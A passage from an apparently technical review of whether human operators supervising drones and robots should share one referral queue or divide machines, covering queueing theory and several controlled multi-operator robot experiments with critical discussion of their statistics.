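Mandelbaum and Reiman also argue that if the server may interrupt a case and return to it later, a combined system can always do at least as well as separate ones, because it can reproduce whatever the separate ones do. But their model leaves out the effects of interrupting an operator. She has to rebuild her situation awareness when she returns to the case, and a drone she is steering by hand can't wait while she handles another one.

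### Rothkopf and Rech's objections, and the replies

Rothkopf and Rech (1987) raised several of these doubts in *Perspectives on Queues*, a short article arguing that combining queues, especially queues of people, can be counterproductive. They cited longer service times and higher costs in combined queues, customers' reactions, and customers' freedom to switch between separate lines. They also noted that nobody had published a before-and-after study of such a change. Researchers have since studied these changes in hospitals and shops, where employees sometimes slow down when they share a queue.

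The argument about switching is that the standard comparison makes separate lines look worse than they are, because it assumes customers never change lines. Shoppers do move when the next till is free. *On Jockeying in Queues* showed for two servers that if customers instantly move to the shorter line whenever the lengths differ by more than one, average delays are the same as with a single queue. A stopped drone can't change lines by itself, but software can move its referral to another operator.

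Sending each referral to the right operator on arrival works nearly as well as a shared queue. *Comparison of Policies for Routing Customers to Parallel Queueing Systems* (1987) studied two groups of servers with separate queues, where each customer joins one queue on arrival and stays there. The best possible routing would produce delays almost identical to those of a combined group, and choosing the queue with the shortest expected delay came close to that in every simulation. A command post could therefore give every referral a named owner on arrival, and this need not add much waiting time. It does not solve the problem of familiarity, because the owner may never have seen the machine before.

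Defenders of shared queues have mostly replied by identifying conditions under which sharing still helps. According to *Sharing Servers in Non-Markovian Queueing Systems with Delay Objectives* (1988), one team can efficiently serve several queues as long as their service times do not differ too much. Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021), in *Pooled vs. Dedicated Queues when Customers Are Delay-Sensitive*, review the later literature and cite a proof by Andradóttir and colleagues that sharing still shortens the average wait when servers sometimes fail. This result supports sharing in posts where operators leave their desks.

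Priorities and routing can keep short cases from waiting behind long ones, but they can't give an operator the knowledge she needs to quickly handle a case from a machine she hasn't been watching. For a command post, longer service time is therefore the most serious of Rothkopf and Rech's reasons against a shared queue.

### When the queue changes the referrals

So far we have assumed that referrals arrive at the same rate however many are waiting. But in the model by Gao and colleagues, a waiting robot sends no further requests, so the queue can never be longer than the number of robots.

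Suppose each of 24 drones runs for an average of 30 minutes between referrals, and two operators again need 2 minutes per case. If stopped drones kept sending referrals, both operators would be busy 80% of the time, as in the earlier example. Because stopped drones send none, the mean wait with 12 drones per operator is 2.8 minutes instead of 8, and sharing reduces it to 1.4. The saving shrinks from 4.4 minutes to 1.3, but the tolerance for extra handling roughly doubles, from 13 seconds to 25. The waits are shorter partly because stopped drones are doing no work. The average number of stopped drones, which is 3.3 with divided queues and 2.5 with a shared one, is therefore a better measure of what sharing achieves.

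Other referrals expire, for example when a vehicle drives out of view or the drone's battery runs low and it turns back. Cao, He and colleagues (2020), in *To Pool or Not to Pool*, simulated a service with 100 servers and 20% more work than they could handle, in which customers would wait an average of 4 minutes before giving up. With a shared queue, almost everyone had to wait, and 37% waited 20 seconds or less. With separate queues, where each arrival joined the shortest, 55% waited 20 seconds or less, because about half found a free server. The others waited longer than with a shared queue, which raised the mean wait from 44 seconds to 61. About 17% gave up under either arrangement.

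Separate queues may therefore be better during an overload if an answer is useful only within seconds. But the result depends on sending each case to the shortest queue, so it doesn't support giving each operator a fixed set of machines. The result also comes from a service far larger than most command posts, and in a small team, separate queues would leave operators idle more often.

Machines can also decide whether to ask. Queueing theorists call it *balking* when a customer sees the queue and stays away. Sunar and colleagues proved that when customers make this choice freely, demand is high and the service is valuable enough, a shared queue can raise the average time in the system so much that customers are worse off overall. In some of their numerical examples, the total benefit to customers, after subtracting the cost of waiting, fell by more than 95%. Sharing becomes advantageous again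 if someone controls admission or charges a suitable fee. Each customer who joins delays others, and a fee makes customers take that into account.

In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, Raeissi and Farinelli (2018) simulated five boats that monitored water under one operator. When a boat met a problem, it could join the queue or carry on alone, with a 20% to 90% chance of failure depending on the problem. Through trial and error, the boats learned policies that reduced the team's idle time by up to 68% compared with always joining a first-come, first-served queue. Boats that could see the length of the queue waited 40% less on average than boats that could not. The operator would have been busy about 93% of the time if every boat had asked for help, so withholding even a few requests shortened the wait considerably. Failures in this simulation only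 lost the team time, and the policy would be very different if a failure could sink a boat or kill someone.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that carry out office tasks for one person. In its model, an agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it, ask the person, or continue with other parts of its task. The agent can also keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

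Wang and colleagues proved that no priority score based on each task alone always picks the right question to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent and has a 75% chance of being resolved by searching the records, while task B is less urgent and has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task that only she can resolve is also waiting, she should answer B first while the records are searched for A, because that search will probably succeed and leave her free for the third. Someone therefore has to see all the waiting questions to order them well, which favours a shared list.

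The paper's own policy estimates how much any two tasks delay each other when they share the person. Compared with a policy that ignores such delays, it reduced costs by about 1% in portfolios of three or four tasks and by 12% with 48 tasks. It was also tested in a trial with agents running on the language model gpt-6.1-sol. When searching was expensive, it saved 11% if the person was rarely available but nothing if she was always available. The trial used only ten portfolios per setting, and the savings varied widely. The theory also assumes that the person is always right and that a successful search never returns a wrong answer.

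Neither paper compares shared and divided queues for several operators, but together with the proof by Sunar and colleagues, they suggest that when a post changes its queue, it should also revise the rules its drones use to decide when to ask for help. If drones ask whenever the expected wait seems acceptable, shorter waits will bring more referrals and use up part of the gain. Unlike a call centre, which can't program its callers, a post can program its drones, for example by setting a higher threshold for referral when many cases are already waiting. That works only for cases a drone is permitted to settle alone, because a drone that needs a person's authority to act has to wait however long the queue is.

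## Controlled experiments: two operators and 24 simulated robots

Queueing theory shows how much extra handling time would cancel the gain from sharing, but not how much extra time people need or whether they help each other as readily as the theory assumes. Two research groups, one at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University and the other at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied these questions in experiments published between 2009 and 2014. Pairs of volunteers supervised 24 simulated robots, either taking 12 each or sharing all 24.

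### A building search without a list of referrals

Both groups used the same simulator and control software. The robots drove through a cluttered building while the operators looked for victims. Each operator's display showed a small video feed from every robot she was allowed to control, a large feed from the robot she had selected, and a map that the robots built with laser scanners. When she noticed a victim in one of the small feeds, she selected that robot and steered it by hand if the victim had slipped out of view. She then worked out where the robot was and marked the victim's position on the map. At MIT, a mark counted as correct if it was within a metre of the true position. If a victim passed through a robot's camera view and nobody marked it, the software recorded a miss.

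Operators who shared the robots saw the pictures from all 24 and could take over any robot. The two sat at separate displays and could talk as much as they liked.

The robots in these trials sent no referrals, so the operators had no list of open cases to share. They had to find each case by watching 12 or 24 small videos. The trials therefore test shared control of robots more than a shared queue.

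This difference probably makes sharing look less useful than it would be in a command post. A shared queue helps by sending work to idle operators, and the test bed has none, because an operator with no victim in view can keep searching or steer a robot into an unexplored room. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien expected sharing to have a stronger advantage if the robots could report that they needed help.

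Sharing offers a different benefit here, which Wang and colleagues call the "redundant observer" advantage. When two people watch every picture, one may spot a victim that the other has overlooked, but each has twice as many pictures to watch.

### The Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon trials

In the first trial, operators planned the robots' routes themselves by setting waypoints on the map. Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009), in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, called the shared arrangement a "call center". Pairs with individually assigned robots were marginally better at searching larger areas but found no more victims than pairs who shared robots.

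That is roughly what one would expect if both operators were overloaded. In an earlier experiment (*Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*), one operator who had to both plan routes and look for victims could not successfully manage 12 robots. Two such operators with 24 robots have no spare time to help each other, so they gain little from sharing but still spend time coordinating.

The next trial added software that planned the robots' routes automatically. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) compared all four combinations of shared or assigned robots with automatic or manual route planning. Automatic planning improved performance, but the effects of sharing robots rather than assigning them were "equivocal". *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) added that automatic planning may weaken situation awareness.

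Later researchers have given conflicting accounts of this trial. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, write that performance dropped when operators shared the robots, because they risked giving the same robots conflicting goals. Gao and colleagues, citing the 2011 article, report no significant difference in performance and a slightly lower workload for pairs that shared. Gao and colleagues' account fits the original word "equivocal" better, so the trial should not count as evidence that sharing does harm.

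### How pairs organised themselves

Wang and colleagues then looked more closely at the 30 pairs who had shared all 24 robots. The 60 paid volunteers came from the University of Pittsburgh community, and none had controlled robots before. After 30 minutes of training, each pair searched for 25 minutes. Half the pairs had automatic route planning, and the other half set waypoints by hand.

Nobody told the pairs how to divide the work, and three patterns emerged. Under joint control, both operators used all 24 robots on equal terms. Under split control, they divided the robots between themselves, even though either could have controlled any of them. The third pattern, mixed control, is less clearly defined. *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2010) describes it as one operator leading while the other assists, but Wang and colleagues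 also apply the term to pairs that never settled on a strategy.

| | Automatic route planning (15 pairs) | Waypoints set by hand (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with joint control | 8 | 3 |
| Pairs with mixed control | 4 | 3 |
| Pairs with split control | 3 | 9 |
| Victims found, average | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Victims missed, average count | 70 | 43 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 31 s | 19 s |

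The count of misses is so high because operators could miss the same victim on several cameras. Robots with automatic planning moved almost constantly and brought more victims into view, which gave operators more chances both to find them and to miss them. Operators who set waypoints by hand could not keep the whole fleet moving. On average, they gave 7.7 robots only one set of waypoints and gave 4.3 robots none.

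Operators with automatic planning also took 12 seconds longer to mark a victim after selecting a robot. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poorer situation awareness, since these operators had not chosen the routes and had to work out where each robot was. An operator who takes a referral from a drone she has not been watching would have the same problem. But these pairs' position errors were about a fifth smaller, so some of the extra time may have gone into more careful marking.

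Wang and colleagues found that joint pairs located more victims than split pairs and marked them more accurately, but also missed more. They concluded that the results favoured teams who shared authority over the robots.

Automatic planning probably explains a good part of the gaps between joint and split pairs, which weakens this conclusion. The comparison combined pairs with and without automatic planning, and 8 of the 11 joint pairs had it, compared with 3 of the 12 split pairs. Automatic planning by itself raised the number of victims found, the accuracy and the number of misses. The averages in the table imply that, even if strategy had made no difference, joint pairs would have found about 1.7 more victims and missed about 13 more. The published test statistics suggest that the real gaps were roughly twice as large.

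When Wang and colleagues analysed strategy and route planning together, they reported only one effect of strategy, on the number of victims found per square metre explored. It was barely significant (p = 0.042), and they had tested several other measures. The pairs also chose their own strategies, so joint control could be associated with better scores without causing them. Two people who are coping well may be more willing to share all the robots, while a struggling pair may divide them to have fewer pictures to watch.

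Nine of 15 pairs gave up on sharing and divided the robots when they had to set waypoints and had too little time, compared with 3 of 15 when planning was automatic. People who are free to share apparently stop when the work becomes heavy, which is also when helping each other would be most useful in a command post during a surge. Because many of the "shared" pairs were working with divided robots, any difference between the arrangements is harder to detect.

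Wang and colleagues report that nearly half of the marks made under sharing led to deletions, compared with about 16% when operators had their own robots. This is a coordination cost: when two operators can see the same victim, both may mark it, and someone then has to notice and remove the duplicate.

### The MIT trial

The MIT group tested a similar arrangement with better controls. In *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli recruited 48 people aged 19 to 47, about two thirds of them students. They assigned 12 pairs to share all 24 robots and 12 pairs to divide them. All robots planned their own routes. After 15 minutes of training, each pair completed three 25-minute sessions. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the partners had never met.

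The two arrangements did not differ significantly in victims found, marking errors, victims missed, or the time between a victim's first appearance on camera and its marking. That time is the trial's closest measure of queueing delay, because it includes both the wait for an operator's attention and the handling.

The two groups of pairs did work differently, however:

| Average per session | Divided robots | Shared robots |
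|---|---|---|
| Time each operator spent steering by hand | 1,167 s | 1,055 s |
| Time the pair spent talking | 53 s | 178 s |
| Number of exchanges | 9.5 | 31.2 |
| Average length of an exchange | 3.4 s | 5.8 s |
| Marks deleted by the pair | 6.0 | 8.3 |

Pairs who shared the robots talked more than three times as long. They agreed on strategies, told each other what they were doing, and sometimes announced the number of each robot as they took it over. But the amount of talk varied widely, and some pairs said nothing. The difference in deletions was not quite significant (p = 0.066) and was much smaller than in Pittsburgh. The MIT display labelled any robot the partner was steering and showed the two operators' marks in different shades of red, which presumably helped prevent duplicates.

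Some of the talk seems to have been useful. Among pairs who shared the robots, those who talked more made fewer errors, but this was not true of the other pairs. Gao and colleagues infer that partners who shared the robots monitored and corrected each other. The correlation was moderate (r = −0.31), though, and careful people may both talk more and make fewer errors.

### Lower workload and signs of backup behaviour

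After each session, the operators rated their workload on a standard questionnaire covering mental, physical and time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Those who shared the robots reported a lower workload on average than those who divided them, especially less effort and frustration. The partner with the higher workload rating in each pair reported a significantly lower workload when the robots were shared, while the other partner's rating was about the same under both arrangements.

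Gao and colleagues attribute this to *backup behaviour*, in which one team member takes over or corrects the work of another who is overloaded or mistaken. As further evidence, they note that partners who shared the robots differed more in how many victims each found. The better searcher could do more of the work, and the weaker one didn't have to struggle with 12 robots alone.

The workload ratings fit mutual help better than shirking, although either could explain those unequal scores. The higher rating fell and the lower one hardly changed. If one partner had let the other do the work, one would expect the first to report an unusually low workload and the second an unusually high one.

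The evidence for the lower workload is fairly thin. The average difference was barely significant (p = 0.042), and the test appears to have treated all 144 ratings as independent, although they came from 48 people in 24 pairs. An analysis that accounted for this grouping might not find a significant difference. Gao and colleagues also inferred from ratings and scores that partners helped each other, and did not count how often one partner stepped in for the other. A more direct test would deliberately overload one operator and record whether the other took over any of her robots.

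### Forced switching between robots

The MIT trial also compared three ways of deciding when operators should switch robots. In one session, operators decided for themselves. In another, the software used a beep and a text message to suggest moving on after 30 seconds with the same robot. In the third, the software gave the same signal and, if the operator was still with that robot five seconds later, switched her to another one at random.

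Among pairs with divided robots, the average time from a victim's appearance to its being marked was:

- 103 seconds without any signal
- 88 seconds when the software suggested a switch
- 129 seconds when the software forced one

Gao and colleagues suggest that forced switches interrupted unfinished work and that operators then needed time to regain situation awareness. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial can't distinguish between them. The times also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 60 to 70 seconds. Forced switching had no significant effect on the number of victims found, though some participants called it annoying.

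Pairs who shared the robots showed no significant slowdown. If the software switched one operator away from a robot with a victim in view, or if she was busy elsewhere, her partner could take over. Sharing may therefore protect a team against interruptions as well as uneven workloads.

In a command post, suggesting a transfer may work better than forcing one. Software that balances a queue by pulling operators out of unfinished cases could waste more time than it saves, especially if it reassigns them without regard to what each already knows. The MIT software was very crude, because it picked the next robot at random, whether or not that robot needed attention. An operator who takes the next case from a shared queue after finishing one has to learn about a new machine, but she isn't interrupted.

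### A simulation of uneven loads, slow partners and shirkers

Because the trial could test only a few conditions, Gao and colleagues built a simulation of it. Each time a victim appears on camera, a task joins a queue, and it is lost if no operator takes it in time. Two operators who divide the robots between them have separate queues, while two who share the robots have a single queue. Talking makes an operator spend longer on a task but also makes her more likely to correct an error. Operators who share robots can also correct each other's errors.

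Gao and colleagues took most of the simulation's inputs from the trial and ran it 1,000 times for each condition. The simulated results did not differ significantly from those of the real pairs. This is a modest test, because the inputs came mostly from the same trial as the results they were checked against, and results from only 24 pairs could vary a lot by chance. In *Modeling Teamwork of Multi-Human Multi-Agent Teams*, Gao (2013) listed a check against independent data as future work.

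The first scenario varied how the victims were distributed. In divided pairs, when one operator's robots found most of the victims, that operator did most of the work and her partner could not help. In shared pairs, it made no difference which robots found the victims. But when the victims were evenly distributed, divided pairs balanced the work more reliably, because one operator in a shared pair sometimes got considerably more tasks by chance.

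The second scenario slowed one operator until each task took her six times as long as before. She was then busy about three times as long as her partner when the robots were divided between them, but only about one and a half times as long when they shared the robots, because her partner took over many of the tasks. The number of victims found changed little under either arrangement, but misses increased more slowly under sharing.

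In the third scenario, one operator shirked. Whenever she was idle, she had a 20% to 60% chance of ignoring new tasks for five seconds. Under sharing, her partner picked up the extra work. Dividing the robots between the operators now split the work more fairly than sharing did when tasks came evenly from both groups of robots, but sharing was still fairer when nearly all tasks came from one group.

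This scenario shows how shirking would affect a pair, but not how common shirking is. Gao and colleagues think that people can more easily reduce their effort when they share robots, because nobody is solely responsible for any robot, but they did not measure this in the trial. The simulation also does not include an operator who assumes that her partner has already dealt with a case. In a command post, that mistake could be more dangerous than shirking.

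In this simulation, sharing helps when work falls unevenly and unpredictably on the two operators, or when one operator is much slower than the other. It does little when both would have received about the same amount of work without it, and it can do harm if one operator reduces her effort. Gao and colleagues conclude that backup behaviour is worthwhile only when the load is uneven.

This result is compatible with the earlier queueing example, in which sharing shortened the wait even though both operators received equal numbers of referrals, because the two measure different things. The simulation compares how much work each operator does over a whole session, while the queueing formulas also account for brief imbalances. Two operators can do the same total work over a shift and still leave many cases waiting needlessly. A post that checks only whether its operators are equally busy over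 a shift will therefore underestimate how much sharing could shorten its waiting times.

### Did coordination costs cancel a gain?

Neither group found a clear overall difference in performance between shared and divided robots, possibly because coordination cancelled the benefit of sharing. The MIT figures fit this explanation quite well. Pairs who shared robots talked for an extra 124 seconds per session, and each operator spent 111 seconds less steering. The extra talk equals about 11% of the time that operators in divided pairs spent steering. If all of it kept both operators from working, it would amount to an increase of about 11% in handling time. By the earlier break-even calculation, an increase of about that size cancels the gain from sharing for two operators who are busy 80% of the time.

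The match may well be a coincidence. People can talk while they steer or watch the pictures, and the calculation is about waiting times in a queue, which the test bed didn't have. Operators also chose to do some of the steering to explore more rooms, so less steering doesn't necessarily mean that they fell behind. And if the benefit was small, the experiment could have produced a null result without anything offsetting that benefit.

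The trial was also too small to rule out fairly large effects in either direction. The standard deviation of scores between pairs was about four victims. With 12 pairs per arrangement, a rough calculation suggests that the trial would have reliably detected a difference of four or five victims, about a fifth of the 23 that pairs found under the best conditions. It could easily have missed a difference of two. The building also contained a fixed number of victims, so new ones became harder to find as the session went on, which would have hidden some of a faster team's advantage.

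To settle the matter, a trial would have to vary the possible gain and the coordination cost separately. It could give some pairs even loads and others uneven ones, and let only some pairs see which robots each partner was handling. If sharing helped most when loads were uneven and partners had this information, a gain cancelled out by the coordination cost would be a convincing explanation for the null results. Neither group ran such a trial with human pairs, and the simulation can't replace one because Gao and colleagues chose its assumptions.

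*Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators* (Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß, 2023) describes a later trial in which 26 pairs completed tasks with a swarm of 20 simulated robots, with and without the ability to lend robots to each other. Again there was no clear gain in scores, but lending reduced the distance the swarm travelled, and the participants considered it useful. Lending a robot to a colleague differs from letting her answer any referral, so the result applies only loosely to a shared queue and doesn't fill the gap.

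### Novices, pairs and command posts

Almost everyone in these trials was a beginner, and beginners improve quickly. At MIT, the order of the sessions significantly affected the number of victims found, but the team arrangement did not. When Gao and colleagues left out the first session to reduce this learning effect, divided pairs found the most victims without any signal (22.8), and shared pairs found the most with forced switching (22.6). The contrast was not quite significant, but it suggests that the better arrangement may depend on the accompanying software. Patel and colleagues had nine pairs move objects with real robots and found no difference in points between several ways of communicating. They suspected that learning between trials had hidden a difference.

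In *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026), 18 pairs searched for tags with three simulated robots that either partner could use. The pairs found an average of 3.3 tags in their first ten-minute trial and 4.9 in their second. Working in the same room rather than in separate rooms without talking made no significant difference. People who had operated robots remotely before found 4.9 tags over both trials, compared with 2.7 for those who had not. The effect of team organisation has to be quite large to be detectable amid such differences in practice and experience.

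We therefore can't tell from these trials how much of a burden coordination would be for a trained crew. Operators who work together every day may need only a word or two to agree who takes which drone, while strangers need to discuss it. At MIT, though, the four pairs who already knew each other tended to talk more than the others. Experienced crews could also lose more by sharing, since a skilled operator who has followed the same drones all morning has built up more knowledge that is lost when someone else takes over.

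Operators in the Pittsburgh and MIT trials worked in pairs, so the results are also hard to apply to larger teams. In theory, the benefit of sharing a queue grows with the number of operators, but so do the opportunities for confusion. Gao and colleagues expect coordination to become harder in larger teams. *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2015) reports that in teams of three, operators who could all take the same tasks often duplicated each other's work.

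Military posts differ from the test bed in ways that could favour either arrangement. Their drones can signal when they need help, so operators spend less effort noticing cases and a shared queue is more useful. But the simulated robots were all of one kind, either partner could make every decision, and missing a victim only lost the team points. In a real post, approval rules may limit who can help, and a mistake during the changeover could kill someone.

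## Controlled experiments: conflicting commands and unequal knowledge

When two operators share the referral from the drone on the supply road, both may act on it and send the drone opposite orders, or each may assume that the other has taken it, so that nobody acts. The operator who is free may also decide it without knowing that a convoy is due, while the colleague who has followed the drone all morning is busy. The 24-robot trials measured little of this beyond duplicate marks. Other researchers gave pairs of operators more ways to interfere with each other, or gave one partner a poorer view.

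### Robots that obey the last order

In the bomb search by Whetten and colleagues, robots obeyed the last order they received, so partners could override each other. The partners saw the same map and the effects of each other's commands, and could type messages in a chat window.

Sixteen people worked alone and 16 pairs worked together. Half of each group had 12 bombs to find and six robots. The other half had six bombs and 65 mines to find, plus eight mine-sweeping robots. In the first 20 minutes of the bombs-only version, pairs found an average of 7.1 bombs and lone operators found 5. In the version with mines, pairs found an average of 30.5 mines and lone operators found 28.

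Whetten and colleagues offer two explanations, other than coordination costs, for why a second person raised these totals so little. *Task saturation* occurs when extra robots no longer improve performance. With only five buildings to search, the extra robots that a pair kept active hardly sped up the work. *Task diffusion* means that a task becomes harder and less relevant the longer people work on it. Most of the mines lay near the entrances to the buildings, where operators had to clear them before the other robots could go in. The remaining mines were scattered, harder to find and less important. Both effects would hold down a pair's total even if the partners coordinated perfectly.

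Whetten and colleagues inferred these explanations from the set-up and did not test them, as they could have by giving some pairs a larger site. They also don't report how often partners gave a robot opposite orders, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from conflicts. The workload results suggest that conflicts were not a heavy burden. In the version with mines, members of pairs answered more of the simulated commander's questions than lone operators did and felt 27% less time pressure. People who spent much of their time undoing each other's orders would probably have had less attention for the commander.

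### Dividing the work by role

Nobody assigned roles to these pairs, but commonly one partner looked after the mines and the other searched for bombs. The partner who found more mines averaged 26.1 and the other 4.4. Whetten and colleagues measured specialisation as the difference between the numbers of mine-sweepers that the two partners kept active. This difference had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of mines the pair found. The same calculation for the bomb-finding robots gave −0.04.

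The correlation for mines may partly reflect that pairs who used the mine-sweepers more found more mines. If neither partner uses these robots much, the difference in their use is small and the pair finds few mines. The difference can be large only if at least one partner uses many of them. The correlation is also based on only eight pairs.

A drawback of fixed roles is that they can leave one operator with much less to do, as an experiment at Worcester Polytechnic Institute showed. Patel and Pinciroli (2019), in *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had 14 pairs of students build a simple structure with eight real robots. In one session, one partner had to bring each object close to its destination and the other had to push it into its exact position. In the other session, both could do everything. The published test statistic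 implies that, with fixed roles, the partner who brought the objects gave fewer commands in all 14 pairs. When both could do everything, the difference between partners was not significant.

Patel and Pinciroli describe the less active partner as "out of the loop", meaning not engaged or aware enough to contribute well. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of the roles, because fixed roles also restricted each partner to one way of controlling the robots. Still, it suggests that a post should be careful about dividing a case into stages, with one operator identifying the object and another planning the new route. Dividing the work by type of machine, as many of the bomb and mine pairs did, at least gives both operators something to do throughout.

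### A simulation of spare capacity

Whetten and colleagues also simulated how operators could use spare time. In their model, a robot's performance rises while an operator attends to it and falls while she is away. A fully loaded operator returns to each robot only when its performance has fallen to the minimum, but one with spare time can return sooner. When each robot needed attention 10% of the time, one operator could run at most ten robots, but total performance was highest when she ran about five. Two operators with five robots each did better than one operator with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication.

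The size of this benefit depends heavily on the model's settings. When its operator is fully loaded, a simulated robot never exceeds a tenth of its maximum performance, so extra attention can improve it a great deal. The model also leaves out errors and the time needed to switch between robots. Each of the two simulated operators had her own robots, so the result supports adding a second operator but not having the two share robots.

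### Leases and loans

Software can prevent conflicting commands by letting only one person at a time control a robot. In Adekoya and colleagues' system, an operator obtains a "lease" on a robot by opening its control panel or starting to steer it. The software then blocks other operators' commands to that robot until she releases it or stops using it. Each robot appears in white if it is free, in green if the viewer holds it and in red if another operator does.

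The leases prevented simultaneous commands to the same robot throughout the trial. But all 18 pairs had them, so the trial can't show how many conflicts would have occurred without leases, or how much time operators lost when the software blocked them. Participants found it about equally clear who controlled a robot whether they shared a room and could talk or worked in separate rooms without talking. They rated their awareness of what their partner was doing at 5.3 in the same room and 3.9 in separate rooms, and the ease of handoffs at 5.0 and 3.9. So the coloured display seems to have shown who controlled each robot fairly well, but it was much less useful than talking for coordinating what to do next.

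In the Sheffield trial, operators could lend each other robots. Miyauchi and colleagues gave each operator a lead robot to steer and divided 20 other robots between the two leaders. Every robot followed at most one leader at a time, so the partners could not send it conflicting orders. Tasks required between 1 and 12 robots and were all worth the same number of points. The operators saw the arena only through their own lead robot's camera. Each of the 26 pairs worked for ten minutes with lending and ten minutes without it. In 14 pairs, the partners could talk. In the other 12, they didn't know who their partner was and could communicate only by sending requests for robots, which passed along a chain of robots between the two groups.

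With lending, the two groups stayed farther apart (1.45 metres on average, compared with 0.98) and the robots travelled about 7% less. Scores were slightly lower (about 97 points, compared with 103), but not significantly. Miyauchi and colleagues point out that some participants waited for borrowed robots when they could have been working on smaller tasks. Without lending, partners could still complete a large task by bringing both groups to it. Participants also reported a slightly higher workload with lending, but the difference just missed significance (p = 0.056).

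The type of communication had a clearer effect. Pairs who could talk scored 103 points on average, compared with 96 for those who could not. Miyauchi, Talamali and colleagues report in *Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* that many of the highest-scoring silent pairs tried to anticipate what their partner would need. One participant estimated the size of a task to judge how many robots to send. In a later demonstration, two operators used the same method to complete five tasks with physical robots in two and a half minutes.

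Lending drones helps a command post that is short of drones in one place more than it helps a post that is short of operators, because a borrowed drone still needs someone to answer its referrals.

### What partners see and hear of each other

*Improving Human Performance in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, 2020) is a thesis covering eight Worcester studies with 122 participants. Patel names unbalanced workloads, uneven awareness and conflicts between operators as the main problems of shared control. Four of the group's experiments tested whether better displays or conversation help. In each, pairs of students had eight minutes to move six objects with nine robots, for a maximum of eight points. As in the bomb trial, a robot followed the last order it received.

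In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) compared four displays. The first gave no information about the robots' status or the partner's actions. The second showed labels on the robots themselves, along with the partner's commands. The third had panels at the edge of the screen, including a log of the partner's last three actions and a lock icon that let an operator claim an object. The fourth combined the second and third. In their study of direct and indirect communication, Patel and colleagues compared operators who could talk, see information on the display, do both, or do neither. In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021) repeated both comparisons with simulated robots and remote operators.

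| Experiment | People | Understanding of the partner's actions | Workload | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display, real robots | 18 | Best with labels and panels, worst with neither | Least effort with both, no difference in mental demand | No difference |
| Communication, real robots | 18 | Best with talk and display, worst with neither | No difference | No difference |
| Display, simulated robots | 14 | Best with labels and panels, worst with panels alone | Mental demand highest with neither | No difference |
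| Communication, simulated robots | 14 | Best with talk and display, worst with neither | Lowest with both, highest with neither | No difference |

Operators felt that they understood their partners better when they could both talk and see what the other was doing. But all four experiments measured awareness only by self-rating, and someone who was confident but wrong about the situation would also rate her awareness highly. The scores can't settle whether operators actually understood their partners better, because most of the remote pairs finished the task before time ran out, which left little room for scores to differ.

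The two communication experiments gave conflicting results on whether talking is a distraction. Participants working with real robots reported concentrating more when they could not talk, while those working with simulated robots reported concentrating most when they could both talk and use the display. In the experiment with real robots, participants talked mainly at the start, to agree on a plan, and near the end.

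None of the three papers on these experiments reports how often partners gave conflicting orders. The lock icon might have reduced such conflicts, but the researchers did not test it separately from the other panels.

### When one partner has a poorer view

In another part of the remote study, Patel and colleagues gave some operators less information than their partners. Each operator's picture refreshed every 0.25 seconds or every 2.25 seconds. In an earlier test with the same 20 students, delays of up to half a second hardly bothered them, but delays of two seconds or more clearly did. Ten pairs then worked with all four combinations of fast and slow refresh rates.

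Pairs with two fast pictures finished soonest, mixed pairs next, and pairs with two slow pictures last. In mixed pairs, the partner with the slow picture reported poorer information, more effort and a weaker understanding of what the robots were doing. The two partners understood each other's actions about equally well, probably because the voice link had no delay, but talking evidently did not make up for what the partner with the slow picture didn't know about the robots.

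The results conflict on whether the better-informed partner took over more of the decisions. Across all four combinations, people gave the most commands when they had the fast picture and their partner had the slow one, and the fewest when this was reversed, but a direct comparison of the two partners in mixed pairs found no difference. The study also doesn't show whether orders based on an outdated picture replaced better ones. A slow picture makes robots harder to steer and to understand, so the extra effort may have come from either.

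Half of the participants preferred to have the fast picture themselves, even if their partner got the slow one. Five would have taken the slow picture to spare their partner, and four preferred equal pictures even if both were slow. Military operators would face a similar inequality if they received the same drone's video over links of different quality or had different access to intelligence. In such cases, a post probably shouldn't rely on courtesy to settle who decides.

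*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial, in which eight pairs worked in a simulated nuclear power plant. One partner flew a drone with a radiation sensor, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. They had to find and shut off a radiation source and then rescue a dummy. The shared display showed the feeds from both robots' cameras and three fixed cameras, while the separate displays showed each operator only the feed from her own robot's camera. The researchers froze the simulation from time to time to test directly what the operators knew.

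| Average per trial | Same room, shared display | Separate rooms, shared display | Same room, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the situation | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| Delay when work passed between operators | 6.6 s | 11.8 s | 17.3 s |
| Collisions | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |
| Time to complete the mission | 293 s | 352 s | 385 s |
| Workload score | 38 | 58 | 42 |

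Operators with separate displays talked almost twice as much as those who shared one in the same room, yet they knew considerably less. Their workload was not significantly higher. Operators may therefore not feel any extra strain when their picture of the situation is incomplete, so a post can't rely on them to notice.
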